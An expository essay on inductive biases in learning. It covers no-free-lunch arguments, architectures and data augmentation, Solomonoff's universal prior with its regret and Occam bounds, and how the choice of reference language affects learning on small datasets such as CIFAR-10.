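# Inductive biases in learning: simplicity priors, architecture and data augmentation

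## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. Every learning system has one, whether or not its designer chose it, because a finite set of examples doesn't determine the correct outputs for other inputs. Neural networks are puzzling because a large network can fit almost any set of labels, even meaningless ones, yet the rule it learns usually works on new cases. One explanation is that networks share a general preference for simple rules. Another is that much of their success comes from specific design choices, such as using an architecture suited to photographs.

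In supervised learning, the learner receives training data, which consists of examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "cat". It then has to predict the answer for inputs that come without one. To test the trained model, engineers hold back some labelled examples as test data and count how many it gets right. Generalisation means accuracy on examples that were not in the training data.

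Fitting the training data perfectly proves very little about how well a learner will classify new cases. *Learning Issues*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes two agents that sort cases into positive and negative. Agent P treats every case as positive except the negative examples it saw, and agent N treats every case as negative except the positive examples it saw. Both classify every training example correctly, but they disagree about every other case. Nothing in the data favours one agent over the other, or a more sensible rule over both.

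### Restrictions and preferences

Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote Mitchell but widen the term to include consistency. The narrower sense isolates the part that the data cannot settle. In their example, a learner sees a small blue toy cube that stays put on a table and a small red sphere that rolls off. If it attends to size and colour, it concludes that small blue blocks are stable. If it attends to shape, it concludes that cubes are. Both rules fit the examples, but they predict different outcomes for a small blue sphere, so observing one will show which rule was better.

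A restriction bias excludes some functions. *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, from the same textbook, describes a program that predicts whether someone will read an article. Its yes-or-no features allow 16 kinds of article, and the program has seen five of them. It may consider only conjunctions, which are lists of conditions that must all hold. That restriction alone is enough for it to predict that the user will skip an article about music that doesn't involve crime, though it has never seen one. The restriction also makes the program brittle, because if the user does read such an article, no conjunction fits the data and the program can't make predictions.

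A preference bias excludes nothing and ranks what is there. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions, can represent any rule at all over those 16 cases, and the usual algorithms favour small trees over large ones. (They also grow the tree from the top, one question at a time, so the order of the search shapes the result too.)

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a preference of this sort a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with curve fitting. The example fits a polynomial with many terms, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, and adds to the fitting error a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient of the j-th power, with γ greater than 1, so that high powers are penalised more than low ones. If the points lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, since the higher terms would add to the penalty without reducing the error.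 The higher terms are still available when the points follow a more complicated curve. Wilson tried this on three problems of differing complexity, with training sets of various sizes. The penalised 15th-order polynomial did at least as well as a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial in every case.

Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because a preference helps as much on small datasets and does less harm when it is wrong. The toy case only partly supports this, because its penalty already contains a correct guess, that low powers matter more than high ones. A penalty that favored high powers would have steered the fit away from straight lines. A restriction is also the limiting case of a preference, one that gives the excluded functions zero weight.

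### Counting the functions

In the article example, a learner with neither kind of bias would admit every possible rule over the 16 kinds of article. Five observations leave 11 kinds unseen, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 rules still fit. For any unseen kind, 1,024 of these rules predict that the user will read the article and the other 1,024 predict that the user won't.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general version, one of a family of results called no-free-lunch theorems, in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs. A function assigns one output to each input, so there are kⁿ functions. Observing the true output at m inputs fixes those m values and leaves n − m free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the data. Of these, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ give any particular output at any particular unseen input, because that fixes one more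 value. This number is the same for every output, so each of the k outputs is given by 1/k of the functions that agree with the data.

Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? Most people would say 0, on the guess that f(x) = x. But 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion, give each possible value at 0. One of the rivals is

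f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19,

where "modulo 19" means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so the function matches all the data, and it gives f(0) = 9.

The rival looks contrived, but the size of its family alone isn't a reason to reject it. A common diagnosis is that the rival comes from too large a family, since there are 19⁴ = 130,321 cubics modulo 19 and only 19² = 361 straight lines, and learning theory shows that a large family can fit a few points by luck. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 members that includes the rival, made up of the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² and leave the last two coefficients free. If the truth is f(x) = x, the lines do well and this family does badly, and if the truth is the rival, the reverse holds. Low degree isn't a safe rule in general either, since the step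 function that equals 0 below 10 and 10 from there up is easy to describe but very awkward to write as a polynomial.

In Bayesian terms, a learner with no preference among the functions starts from a uniform prior, which gives all 19¹⁹ of them equal probability. Data eliminate the functions inconsistent with the observations and leave the rest equally probable. After three observations, each possible value of f(0) still has probability 1/19, as it did before any data arrived, and the same is true for the other 15 unseen inputs. Further observations don't change the probabilities for inputs that remain unseen, so the learner memorizes the data but never generalizes from them.

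Testing on held-back examples does not help a learner with no inductive bias. Suppose the learner draws functions at random from those that fit, and keeps drawing until one also passes a test on three further inputs. Each draw passes with probability 1 in 6,859, so the learner will eventually find one that does. On the remaining 13 inputs, that function is still right only one time in 19, because it was drawn at random and passed the test by luck.

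Learning is still possible. The count treats every function as equally likely to be the truth, but as Gordon and desJardins note, one learner can still beat another on a particular distribution of problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) goes further and argues that these theorems should play no part in debates about model design. The count establishes only that success on unseen cases requires a bias that suits the problems that actually turn up.

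### Can a learner get its bias from experience?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner without a bias cannot get one from earlier problems, even if straight lines and small decision trees have worked before, because the same counting argument applies to the history of those problems. Suppose each of the 19¹⁹ functions has a number. A history of solved problems is then itself a function, from a problem's place in the sequence to the number of its solution. The learner has seen some values of that function and must guess the next one, which is the original problem with larger numbers. Even after a thousand problems whose answer was always f(x) = x, the sequences that continue with f(x) = x are no more numerous than those that continue with any other given function.

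They retell the argument as a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day the creatures all receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the first generation was a uniform sample of all functions, one in 19 of these survivors survives a new input on day four, the same fraction as on day one. If instead the chemistry that produced the first generation built simple circuits more often than complicated ones, f(x) = x was common from the start, and a much larger fraction survives day four.

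Gordon and desJardins reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They described systems that search for a good bias while they learn, and observed that this search needs its own biases at a higher level. They knew of no system with more than three levels.

So some bias has to come from outside the data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that it should be a preference for short programs, the "universal prior" that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The counting argument alone doesn't establish this. It shows that a learner needs some starting bias, but that bias could be a narrow one. The learner could also start with a weak general preference and acquire many specific ones from experience.

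### Architectures and augmentation

A neural network consists of stacked layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections that exists before training starts.

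In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) rates this design's bias as very weak, since any input can interact with any other. The network receives an image as a long list of pixel values, with no indication of which pixels were neighbours. Shuffling the pixels in the same way in every picture would make the task no harder for it. The design also requires many weights. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* calculates that connecting a one-megapixel greyscale photograph to a layer of just 1,000 units takes a billion of them.

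A convolutional network slides a small template across the image and records how well it matches at each position. A template three pixels square has nine weights, and the network uses the same nine at every position. This design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The second assumption makes each convolutional layer equivariant to shifts, meaning that if the picture moves left, the map of matches moves left with it. (A function is invariant if its output stays the same when the input moves, as the label "cat" should.) Wilson describes the design as a fully connected network with some weights removed and others forced to be equal, which makes it a standard example of a restriction bias. *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance* explains that, because it has fewer free weights, a convolutional network needs less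 training data than a fully connected one.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have an inductive bias, though it contains much less about images than a convolutional network's does. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be fragments of words or patches of an image. Its attention layers use the tokens' content to compute how much each token should draw on each of the others, then update it with a weighted mixture of them. Which parts of the input interact therefore depends on the data. Plain attention ignores order, so engineers add information about position. Variants of attention differ in which tokens may attend to which, and each builds in different assumptions about how the tokens are related. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) classifies these variants by the reorderings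 of the input under which each is equivariant.

Data augmentation adds an inductive bias without changing the network's architecture. The engineer trains the network on altered copies of the examples and keeps the original labels, since a mirror image of a cat is still a cat. Two functions that agree on all the original photographs may disagree on the mirrored ones, and training on both sets favors the function that labels both correctly. Augmentation therefore acts as an inductive bias relative to the original data. This bias is specific to the task, because the engineer has to know which alterations preserve the labels. Mirroring works for photographs of cats, for example, but it turns the letter b into a d.

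### The dispute over simplicity

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Zach Furman proposes that deep learning works because training in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. On this hypothesis, neural networks are a practical approximation to Solomonoff's ideal learner, which considers all programs and favours the short ones. Furman says the idea is widespread among researchers but not yet formal.

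The same disagreement appears in the comments underneath, where a commenter, Artemy, asks what "short program" can mean when every network of a given architecture has the same number of weights, and suggests "simple function" instead. Furman answers that units which never fire and other redundancies can make the program a network effectively runs much smaller than its weight count, and that training responds to this program as well as to the function it computes. Furman also grants that a preference for simplicity is only half of an explanation, because real-world tasks must also have simple solutions, and that fact about the world needs its own explanation. Another commenter, Alex, agrees with Furman and says that the world has a specific bias and that networks have the same one. Alex calls it a simplicity bias, but admits that changing the programming language can make a complicated thing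 count as simple.

Artemy's objection starts from the ordinary reading of no-free-lunch, that a good model of images needs assumptions about images. A preference for simple programs, by contrast, is supposed to work in every domain alike. If generic architectures already have this preference, the main difficulty should be in training, where we have to find a simple function that also fits the data, rather than in choosing the bias. But the choice of architecture and the use of augmentation do seem to affect how well networks generalise, which suggests to Artemy that networks need some inductive bias beyond algorithmic simplicity. Another way to think about it is that the additive constant, the fixed number of bits by which program lengths in two languages can differ, matters more when the dataset is smaller.

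The parenthetical point in the objection would still allow a weaker form of the simplicity view. A fixed number of extra bits matters less as examples accumulate. If those bits are the only difference between a convolutional network and a generic one, the gap in performance should close with enough data. A gap that remained at every dataset size would need another explanation, such as training that fails to find the simple function even though the architecture can express it.

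## What does a Solomonoff-style prior assume, and what does it guarantee?

A general preference for simple rules needs a measure of simplicity that applies equally to pictures, sentences and number sequences. Algorithmic information theory uses the length of computer programs, written in bits in a fixed reference language. This can be any programming language or universal machine that can run every algorithm. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of one million ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of one million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,000 have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

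Any rule a computer can follow also has a complexity, since its code is a string. The rule f(x) = x needs very little code, while the cubic that matched it at 4, 8 and 11 needs extra bits to specify those numbers. Switching to another reference language changes K(x) by at most the additive constant.

### From program lengths to probabilities

Solomonoff's universal prior turns program lengths into probabilities. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, describes it as the probability that a universal computer outputs a given string when its program is chosen by coin flips. Suppose no valid program is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends. The chance of flipping a particular 20-bit program is then 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the chance of flipping a particular L-bit program is 2⁻ᴸ. The probabilities of all valid programs add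 up to at most 1, because no series of flips can begin with two different programs.

The prior probability of some data x, written M(x), is the chance that the machine's output starts with x. It equals the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all the programs that produce x, where L is a program's length in bits, so short programs contribute most but long ones still count. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, traces this to Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, and to Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits.

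Hutter, a leading defender of Solomonoff's prior, also explains how it escapes the no-free-lunch argument. The prior treats all programs of the same length as equally likely, not all functions. If we pad every program with irrelevant bits until all have the same length, a 10-bit program has 1,024 times as many padded versions as a 20-bit one, so whatever it computes turns up 1,024 times as often.

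To predict the next bit, the learner conditions on the past:

M(next bit | past) = M(past followed by next bit) / M(past).

Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 12-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 01010101 and then only ones. Their weights are 2⁻¹² and 2⁻²⁰, a ratio of 256 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 256/257, or about 0.996. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the remaining weight. The real prior sums over infinitely many programs.

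### The central guarantee

The main result holds for any weighted mixture of predictors. Let predictor i assign probability νᵢ(x) to a whole sequence x, and give it a weight w(i) greater than zero, with weights that sum to at most 1. The mixture assigns x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)ν₁(x) + w(2)ν₂(x) + …

Every term is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ w(i)νᵢ(x). Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

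−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

At each step, a predictor's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that then occurred. The loss is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. Adding the losses corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, and their product is the probability of the whole sequence, so the mixture's total log loss on a sequence x is −log₂ ξ(x). This total therefore exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits, however long the sequence and whatever its source. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls this difference in total loss the regret. With the weight 2⁻ᴷ, the regret is at most K bits.

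If a 20-bit program generates a sequence exactly, then as a predictor it gives probability 1 to every bit of the sequence, so its loss is zero. The mixture then loses at most 20 bits in total, however long the sequence is. It loses at least one bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

Many processes are partly random, and no predictor can foresee each bit. Let μ be the true probability distribution behind the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff's bound concerns the gap between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1. Square this gap at each step, take its expected value, and add up the results over all steps. The total is at most

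(ln 2 / 2) K(μ).

The proof applies the regret bound to μ itself. On average, the mixture loses at most K(μ) bits more than μ does, or K(μ) ln 2 nats. The expected extra loss at each step, in nats, is at least twice the expected squared gap between the two predictions, so the expected sum of squared gaps is at most K(μ) ln 2 / 2. If μ has a 20-bit program, this bound is about 6.93. Each step with a gap above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 693.

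Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends the bound to sequences of any finite set of symbols and to other measures of loss, including the number of wrong guesses. Suppose again that μ has a 20-bit program, and that a forecaster who knew μ would make 10,000 mistakes on average. By Hutter's formula, a forecaster who used the mixture would make at most about 770 more on average.

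The regret bound assumes nothing about the data, but it compares the mixture only with the predictors it contains. Solomonoff's error bound assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg treats this as a real but very broad inductive assumption and finds it hard to evaluate. A more modest defence relies on the regret bound alone. Any prediction method that people can build is presumably computable, so the mixture competes with all of them even if nature is not computable.

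Neither bound determines when the errors occur. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one typical picture whose complexity is about a million bits. The total bound allows up to a million errors, though anyone who had seen the picture a few times would expect it again. A refined bound counts only the bits the learner still needs to describe the process, given the data so far. After the first picture, it allows only a small constant number of further errors.

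### From sequences to labelled examples

Hutter notes that classification fits the same framework if the sequence alternates between inputs and labels and the learner predicts only the labels. Engineers usually want one good rule, not an average over infinitely many. The minimum description length principle is to choose the rule that minimizes the total length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the data given the rule.

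Suppose 1,000 examples each have a yes-or-no label. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. A 100-bit rule that gets 20 of them wrong needs about 10 more bits to state the number of errors and 138 to locate them, for a total of 248. A 300-bit rule with no errors takes 310 bits, including the 10 for the number of errors. The principle therefore selects the shorter rule despite its errors, because the longer one adds 200 bits of code and saves only 138 bits of corrections.

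This is another form of the universal prior's preference. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) gives the description length of a rule with prior weight w as −log₂ w bits. The rule with the shortest total description is therefore the most probable one given the data.

Proving that a rule with a short description will work on new cases takes a further argument, and the Occam bound provides one when the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The argument begins with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that applies to a single rule fixed before anyone sees the data. With n examples, the probability that the rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Ebtekar and colleagues review this step and the difficulty it leaves, which is that a learner picks its rule after seeing the data. This limit on error therefore has to hold for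 every rule at once.

Program lengths solve this problem. Choose a small overall probability of failure δ, and allow each rule a share of it equal to δ × 2⁻ᴷ, where K is that rule's complexity. The shares add up to at most δ, because the weights 2⁻ᴷ add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

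true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a rule of 100 bits and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.19 with 1,000 examples and 0.06 with 10,000. If the rule makes no training errors, these values are upper bounds on its true error, with 95% confidence. For a 1,000-bit rule with 1,000 examples, the added term is 0.59, which makes the bound useless for a yes-or-no problem, because a coin flip has an error of only 0.5.

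The bound holds whether or not the true rule is simple, but it is too weak to be useful if no short rule fits the data well.

### Why the ideal cannot be run

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one existed, a short program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits and print that string. The string would then have a program shorter than a million bits, which contradicts its complexity.

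Trying out all the short programs doesn't solve the problem, because some will still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print x. Even tiny programs can run for a very long time. Ebtekar and colleagues give figures for Turing machines, a minimal model of a computer whose programs consist of a few "states". Among five-state machines, the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. One known six-state machine takes vastly more steps than there have been femtoseconds since the Big Bang.

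No computable method can match this guarantee. Hilary Putnam published the argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, a program can compute the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and output a bit to which it gave one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor loses at least one bit on it at every step, while the program that generates it loses nothing.

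Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it isn't computable. Its prior M(x) can still be approximated by running all programs in parallel and raising the estimate each time another program prints x. This estimate approaches the true value from below. But a prediction divides one such estimate by another, so it can rise or fall as the two estimates improve.

Sterkenburg extends Putnam's argument to show that the predictions themselves have no computable approximation from below. If they had one, we could build a sequence by writing ones until the approximation shows that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. Each run of ones must end, because an endless run would be computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The resulting sequence is also computable, but the predictor gives a 1 a probability above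 one half just before every 0, so it never learns the pattern, which contradicts its guarantee. Estimates of the predictions do settle in the limit, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

A computable variant has to give up part of the guarantee. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) penalises programs for running time as well as length. In one version, a program of L bits that needs t steps to produce the data has weight 2⁻ᴸ/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as adding one bit does. All the programs that need more than t steps have a combined weight below 1/t, so a computer can reach any desired accuracy by ignoring them once t is large enough. By the mixture argument, the regret against a program of L bits that needs t steps is at most L + log₂ t bits. For a 20-bit rule that takes a million steps, the bound is therefore about 40 bits instead of 20.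 Putnam's argument still applies, but the sequence that the speed prior fails to predict is slow to compute, because generating it involves running the speed prior.

Hutter lists the speed prior, minimum description length and ordinary file compressors among the workable approximations to the ideal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that relying on such approximations weakens a common defense of the ideal. Defenders often answer worries about the choice of reference language by saying that the resulting predictors converge as data accumulate, but different computable approximations don't always converge.

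Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the ideal predictor's regret bound holds for every sequence only under log loss, where the predictor can hedge by giving both outcomes some probability. If it must guess 0 or 1 each time, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Always guessing that sequence's more common bit would be right at least half the time. No program can generate the sequence, so this result doesn't conflict with the limit of 20 mistakes in the earlier example.

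### Does the preference for simplicity do the work?

Sterkenburg's main objection is that Occam's razor plays no part in the guarantee. The proof of the regret bound relies only on each predictor's weight being greater than zero. The mixture therefore assigns any sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any given predictor assigns it. Sterkenburg calls this property dominance and argues that it alone makes the method reliable. If we swapped the weights of a 20-bit program and a 500-bit program, the mixture would still eventually learn both programs' patterns, but it could now lose 500 bits to the short program and only 20 to the long one.

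A mathematical equivalence between ways of constructing the prior supports this. Applying the coin-flip construction to every suitable universal machine yields exactly the same set of priors as taking mixtures with every computable choice of positive weights. Using a biased coin also yields this set, even though a program's probability then no longer depends on its length alone. Sterkenburg concludes that the link between high probability and short programs comes from one way of writing the prior, and that the guarantee does not depend on that link.

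The objection is correct about success in the long run, but with limited data the size of the weights matters a great deal. In the Occam bound with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a weight of 2⁻²⁰ gives an added term of 0.09, and a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ gives 0.42. However, the bound holds for any weights fixed before seeing the data. It is tighter when the prior gives more weight to the rules that turn out to work, but it doesn't establish that those rules will be short.

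Sterkenburg also doubts that the ideal gives engineers much guidance. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. But any computable method counts as an approximation to some version of the ideal, given a suitable choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg thinks that, without an argument for a particular machine, advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than considering as many hypotheses as possible, and recommends that researchers instead study the specific inductive bias of each method.

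Hutter defends the size of the universal weights by showing that, for every process in the mixture, their bounds are at most a constant worse than those of any other weighting that a short program can compute. A weighting that singled out some arbitrary 500-bit rule could do much better on that rule, but its program would have to contain the rule, so it wouldn't be short. Hutter reads this as a justification of Occam's razor but admits that it is "more of a bootstrap argument", because the choice of which processes to include already relied on the razor. The comparison is also limited to weightings that are themselves simple, so it would not persuade someone who doubted that simplicity matters.

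Hutter takes a different approach in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). He assumes that all computable universes exist, and that ours is a uniform random draw from the programs consistent with what we have observed. Under this assumption, the simplest theory that fits the observations is the most likely to predict correctly. Hutter stresses that the assumption has no built-in bias towards simple models, but it requires counting programs rather than the functions they compute, and this choice already gives short programs their advantage.

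In the newest defence, Ebtekar, Hutter and colleagues give up on an absolute notion of simplicity. They cite Sterkenburg and accept that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose preferring what is accessible instead, meaning what a short program can produce using all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with one short command. In the earlier puzzle, a learner can easily propose f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. It cannot pick out the rival cubic as easily until it has seen all three examples, because specifying the cubic requires the information in them.

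They prove that a rival can outpredict this version of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. They measure this information by how many bits access to the code would save in describing the data. Long code irrelevant to the data, such as a list of random numbers, gives no advantage. They also prove that a procedure with r bits of new instructions can create, on average, at most about r bits of such information. A rival that did much better would therefore need facts that nobody had available, such as the test answers.

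This is a stronger reply to Sterkenburg than the earlier ones, because it explains why some predictors deserve more weight without claiming that the world is simple. But it also makes the preference much less general. On a computer with the usual software libraries, a short command can call up a convolutional network, so a prior based on accessibility already favours a design that suits images. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a learner with unlimited computing power could have discovered the transformer without modern knowledge. They leave open how much of its design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is a historical accident.

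## How much does the choice of language matter on a small dataset?

The additive constant can outweigh everything else when data are scarce, though it is harmless when they are plentiful. How much data is needed to make it harmless depends on what we count as part of the language. For one compact vision architecture, the constant is worth as much as 674 labelled photographs if the language already includes software for neural networks, and perhaps 48,000 if it doesn't.

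### Translating between languages

The invariance theorem states that for any two reference languages A and B there is a constant c such that the complexity of every string x in A is within c bits of its complexity in B. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, gives the usual short proof. Language A can run every algorithm, so it can run an interpreter for B. Suppose this interpreter takes c bits. Put it in front of the shortest B program for x, and the result is an A program that outputs x. Therefore

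K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

An interpreter for A written in B gives the same inequality with A and B swapped. The two interpreters may have different lengths, but both inequalities hold if we use the larger one. Neither length depends on x.

The argument carries over to the universal prior. If coin flips choose a program in A, the first c flips spell out the interpreter with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and the remaining flips then choose a random program in B. So the prior based on A gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the prior based on B gives it. The total log loss of a learner that uses A is therefore at most c bits higher than that of one that uses B. If c is 1,000 bits and the learner makes a million predictions, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

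Sterkenburg points out that the constant bound on the difference between two languages is reassuring only if we choose the languages first and then let the data grow, so that the complexity per symbol converges to the same value in both. If we start from one particular sequence and choose the languages afterwards, its two complexities can differ by any amount. Even with the languages fixed, any two Solomonoff predictors will disagree forever on some sequences, though their total losses will differ by no more than the constant.

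### A language that reverses the ranking

Sven Neth gives a simple example in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. A learner that favors shorter programs has seen ten zeros and must predict the next bit. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever is longer because it needs a counter, so the learner expects another zero. But in what Neth calls a "gruesome" language, the second program is shorter.

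Such a language is easy to construct. Suppose that in language A the all-zeros program takes 12 bits and the switching program takes 40. Define language B by two rules:

- The one-bit program 0 prints ten zeros and then ones forever.
- Any program that starts with 1 runs the rest of its code as an A program.

B can still run every algorithm, and it makes every A program only one bit longer. But in B the switching rule takes 1 bit and the all-zeros rule takes 13. If these are the only two candidates, a learner that uses A gives odds of about 268 million to 1 that the next bit is a zero, while a learner that uses B gives odds of 4,096 to 1 that it is a one.

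The constant between these languages is at least 39 bits, because an interpreter for B has to contain the switching rule. In general, the constant includes whatever rules one language has built in and the other lacks. The loss here is limited, because if the next bit is a zero, the learner that uses B loses about 12 bits, discards the switching rule and predicts zeros from then on.

Muhlstein proves that for any finite dataset, and any finite set of rules that fit it, we can choose a language that puts those rules in any order we like. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who showed in 2015 that a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given length. Muhlstein adds that no language is fundamentally simpler than the rest, because each is the simplest by its own measure, under which every other language needs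 an interpreter.

Learning theory doesn't settle the choice either. Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam’s Razor* (2020) examines a theorem that computer scientists cite in favour of simple rules, and proves a very similar one that, on the same interpretation, would justify preferring complex rules. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms, and that these elements rule out an "Anti-Occam" version. They defend the algorithms as a practical tool, not as a proof of Occam's razor. The Occam bound holds for any weights fixed before the data arrive, so it favours neither simple nor complex rules.

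However, fixing the weights in advance does exclude the worst adversarial languages. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs, each in one of ten categories. Only somebody who had already seen the labels could design a language in which a one-bit program reproduces all 500 and labels all other photographs "frog". A rule unrelated to the photographs would match all 500 labels by luck about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ tries. The practical worry is that a language chosen in good faith has no shortcuts for images, so a useful rule takes a lot of code.

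### What a vision architecture costs

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this cost is small. Their example is ConvMixer, a vision model that they describe as near the state of the art and that fits into 280 characters of code for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Trockman and Kolter designed the model to be as plain as possible (*Patches Are All You Need?*, 2022). It cuts an image into small patches, then repeatedly applies a pair of convolutions, one that combines information from different positions and one that combines different features at the same position.

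At 8 bits per character, 280 characters come to 2,240 bits. For comparison, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training examples. Without a model, listing each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so listing them all takes 166,096 bits, which is the most any rule could save.

Describing the architecture adds 0.045 bits per label when spread over 50,000 labels, but 4.48 bits per label over 500, which is more than it takes to encode each label by blind guessing. With fewer than about 674 labels, listing the labels takes less space than describing the architecture, even if the architecture then predicted every label perfectly.

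All of these code lengths are upper limits, since shorter code for the same model may exist and no program can find the shortest in general. Solomonoff's mixture also contains a very short program that guesses blindly, so an ideal learner's loss never rises much above 3.32 bits per label, and it would not lose the extra 4.48 bits. At 500 labels, the regret bound for this architecture no longer guarantees better predictions than guessing.

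The count leaves out the network's weights. That is legitimate for Solomonoff's mixture, because a program in the mixture can train the network on the labels seen so far and then predict the next one. Goldblum and colleagues bound something different, the cost of stating a finished classifier along with the labels, so they have to include the weights. If K is the complexity of the trained classifier and n the number of labels, then

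bits per label ≤ average log loss + (K + 2 log₂ K + constant) / n.

The convolutional networks had only 2,000 to 5,000 parameters and were compressed after training to keep K small. They still reduced the CIFAR-10 labels to well below 166,096 bits. The code for the architecture and the decompressor took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits.

Both counts leave out the software libraries. ConvMixer's 280 characters call PyTorch's ready-made convolutions, and training the network also requires code that computes how to adjust the weights. If the necessary parts of the libraries came to 20,000 characters (a figure assumed for illustration), they would take up 160,000 bits. That would leave only 6,096 bits of the label budget, or 0.12 per label.

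| Code included | Bits | Bits per label, 500 labels | Bits per label, 5,000 labels | Bits per label, 50,000 labels | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer in 280 characters | 2,240 | 4.48 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 674 labels |
| Goldblum and colleagues' model and decompressor | 20,000 | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 6,021 labels |
| ConvMixer with libraries (assumed size) | 160,000 | 320 | 32 | 3.2 | 48,165 labels |

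Goldblum and colleagues also consider an engineer who chooses among 100 million trained models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples. They calculate that, with 99% probability, the chosen model's error on those examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. They expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough even for choosing among all models that fit into 280 characters. The Occam bound roughly supports this. With 50,000 held-back examples and 99% confidence, the chosen model's true error exceeds its measured error by at most 12.5 percentage points. With 500 examples, the limit is above 100 points, which makes the bound useless. The bound is also useless with 50,000 examples if the code takes 160,000 bits.

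The 160,000 bits of code are small relative to the data if the learner has to predict the photographs as well as their labels. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The whole training set comes to about 1.23 billion raw bits, and the code is about 0.013% of that. With only 500 photographs, there are 12.3 million raw bits, and the code is 1.3% of them.

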